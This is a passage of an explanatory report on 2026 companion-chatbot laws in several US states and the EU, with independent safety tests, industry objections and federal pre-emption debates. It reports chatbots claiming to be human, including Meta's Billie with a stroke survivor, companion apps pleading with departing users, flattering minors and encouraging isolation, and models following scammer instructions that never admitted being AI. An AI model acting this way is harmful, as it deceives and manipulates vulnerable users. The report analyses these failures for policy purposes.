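Oregon and Washington passed their laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law requires "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing distress after a referral but doesn't define the term, so a company may not know whether it has to show the helpline again or call somebody.

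Washington comes closest to addressing what Billie did. Besides notices, it requires companies to take measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, apparently to adults as well as children. A user who misses or forgets the notice should therefore still get an honest answer if they ask. Washington also places limits on chatbots praising minors excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks or encouraging them to isolate themselves from family. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that some of these terms are vague and could cover harmless remarks.

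California's second law, known as Adam's Law, is the most detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). A company must either determine each user's age or apply most of the child protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will largely do this by using an age signal from the phone's operating system. On the web, companies could not rely on a user's own statement of age under the state's proposed regulations.

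A company that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed one. The default settings must turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has an exception for users aged 16 or over, but only if the company has controls to stop its safety measures from weakening, a problem OpenAI admitted after Adam Raine's death. The law mentions limits on long conversations as one possible control. Companies may still use stored information to keep a child safe.

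The law also requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. They include claiming to be human or to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging the child from taking breaks. Several would cover the way companion apps plead with users who say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues found in their research.

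If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It should not notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. After a death or serious self-harm that it knows is connected to the conversations, the company must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could help families who would otherwise have only partial logs.

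Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress.

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in California's rules for known minors. It deletes the older law's special provisions for them when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its replacements start on 1 July. In between, California would have no specific rule requiring break reminders for children, though the general notice and the suicide protocol would remain.

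New York's second law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law defines a dozen unsafe features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. One definition in the New York State Senate's bill text covers replies with the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". This is much closer to the American deception standard before 1983 than to the FTC's current reasonable-consumer standard. New York did not write a similar rule for adults, though one would have suited Wongbandue's case.

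Companies can't use their terms of service to escape New York's law, which voids contract terms that waive liability or shift it to users, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The law does not let injured children sue under it directly.

| Law | In force | Notice to adults | Rules for children | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Same as for adults | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
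| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | Hourly notices, limits on manipulation | Suits under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Oregon | January 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it human | Break reminders, no simulated emotional dependence | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
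| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Unchanged | Time limits, memory off, 14 restricted behaviours | Prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | Unchanged | Ban on a dozen unsafe features | Attorney general, who can seek damages or a shutdown |

### The European duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. Providers must make this clear no later than the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. That duty applied to new systems from August, but amendments gave systems already on the market until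 2 December.

The exception raises the same problem as California's "reasonable person" standard, because what is obvious to an observant consumer may not be obvious to a man recovering from a stroke. Under an explanatory recital, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but only to the extent that the system is meant for them too. Meta offered Billie to adults of any age, so a regulator could argue that it was meant for older people too.

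Article 50 doesn't expressly forbid a false answer later in the conversation, but a regulator could argue, as under American consumer law, that such an answer makes the notice ineffective. Washington's law expressly covers such answers, so the argument isn't needed there.

### Do the safeguards work?

The independent evidence comes mostly from people posing as users, and most of it dates from 2025. That August, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent ChatGPT's model 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. In September, two other campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI's characters and accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes.

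In these tests, safeguards failed under conditions a real child could easily create. The results do not measure how often real children received harmful replies, because the testers were trying to elicit them and the groups decided what counted as harmful. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors two months later, so the second result no longer describes what a child correctly identified as a minor would see.

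In a study led by Ryan McBain at the research organisation RAND, clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions, but the chatbots were inconsistent on those rated in the middle. The study used single questions, so it can't show whether the safeguards would keep working over a long conversation.

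Parental controls work only on the child's linked account. When OpenAI introduced them in autumn 2025, a Washington Post columnist got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. An alert about a simulated conversation on self-harm took about a day to arrive. Estimating age from behaviour doesn't depend on a linked account, but it makes errors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, who would then lose the protections meant for them.

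Published rules about honesty have also failed in practice. In Gressel and colleagues' test, models following a scammer's instructions never admitted to being an AI. Developers have released newer models since and may have fixed this. An outsider could check for very little money, which makes it a good test for a regulator to repeat after every major update.

None of these tests used a persona with memory loss or confusion. It would not be hard to write one, such as a retired man who mentions a stroke, loses track of the conversation and asks several times whether he is talking to a real person. Without such tests, nobody outside the companies can know whether chatbots respond to people like him better than Billie responded to Wongbandue.

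Adam's Law requires independent audits, but the first audits of chatbots already on the market are not due until January 2029. The public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of many specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### The companies' case

Companies and their allies object to these rules on grounds of autonomy, privacy and cost. The autonomy objection is strongest for adults who know they are talking to a chatbot. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion chatbot, Replika, and many users described something like grief. The company restored it for existing users the next month. Suddenly taking away a product can hurt people who have become attached to it. This is a reason to be careful when changing a companion's behaviour, but it doesn't justify letting a companion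 claim to be human.

Privacy is a more serious problem for laws that depend on age, because a company can't identify children without checking adults too. The Business Council of New York State made this objection to an earlier version of the state's new law. Age data can also leak. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord reported that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent the documents to prove their age. To address both concerns, New York's law requires that there be a way to verify age without government identification and that age data be deleted afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

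Contacting relatives involves similar risks. A teenager may be in distress because of a parent, and an adult's spouse may be abusive. California's exception for dangerous parents is sensible, though a chatbot company will often know only the child's side. For adults, contacting someone they chose while well is easier to defend than contacting someone the company picks.

The American Innovators Network argued that a companion bill to Adam's Law would burden startups disproportionately, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the same bill was too weak. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork that is expensive to follow and protects children poorly. Ambrose prefers transparency,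 parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and bans. MultiState sees more agreement, since the enacted laws all require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Still, a small company may have to track hourly notices in one state and three-hour notices in another. It could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but that would interrupt adults every hour.

The cost objection is weak against a rule that a chatbot must answer honestly when someone sincerely asks whether it is human, because the rule requires no age check or human reviewer.

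### Congress and pre-emption

A federal law could replace the patchwork, but Congress has not agreed on one. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four other bills, some dealing with chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). One of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the committee unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

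Senators have also introduced bills on companion chatbots. In June 2026 John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a ban on romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Like most of the state laws, these bills are mainly about minors.

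The other dispute is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month the White House was offering to support online safety laws in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

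If a federal law overrode state AI laws, its effect on chatbot rules would depend on its exceptions. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which can't override state law by itself, called for a federal framework that would leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress kept only that exception, the rules for minors could survive, but adults might lose New York's required notices and the protection of Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human.
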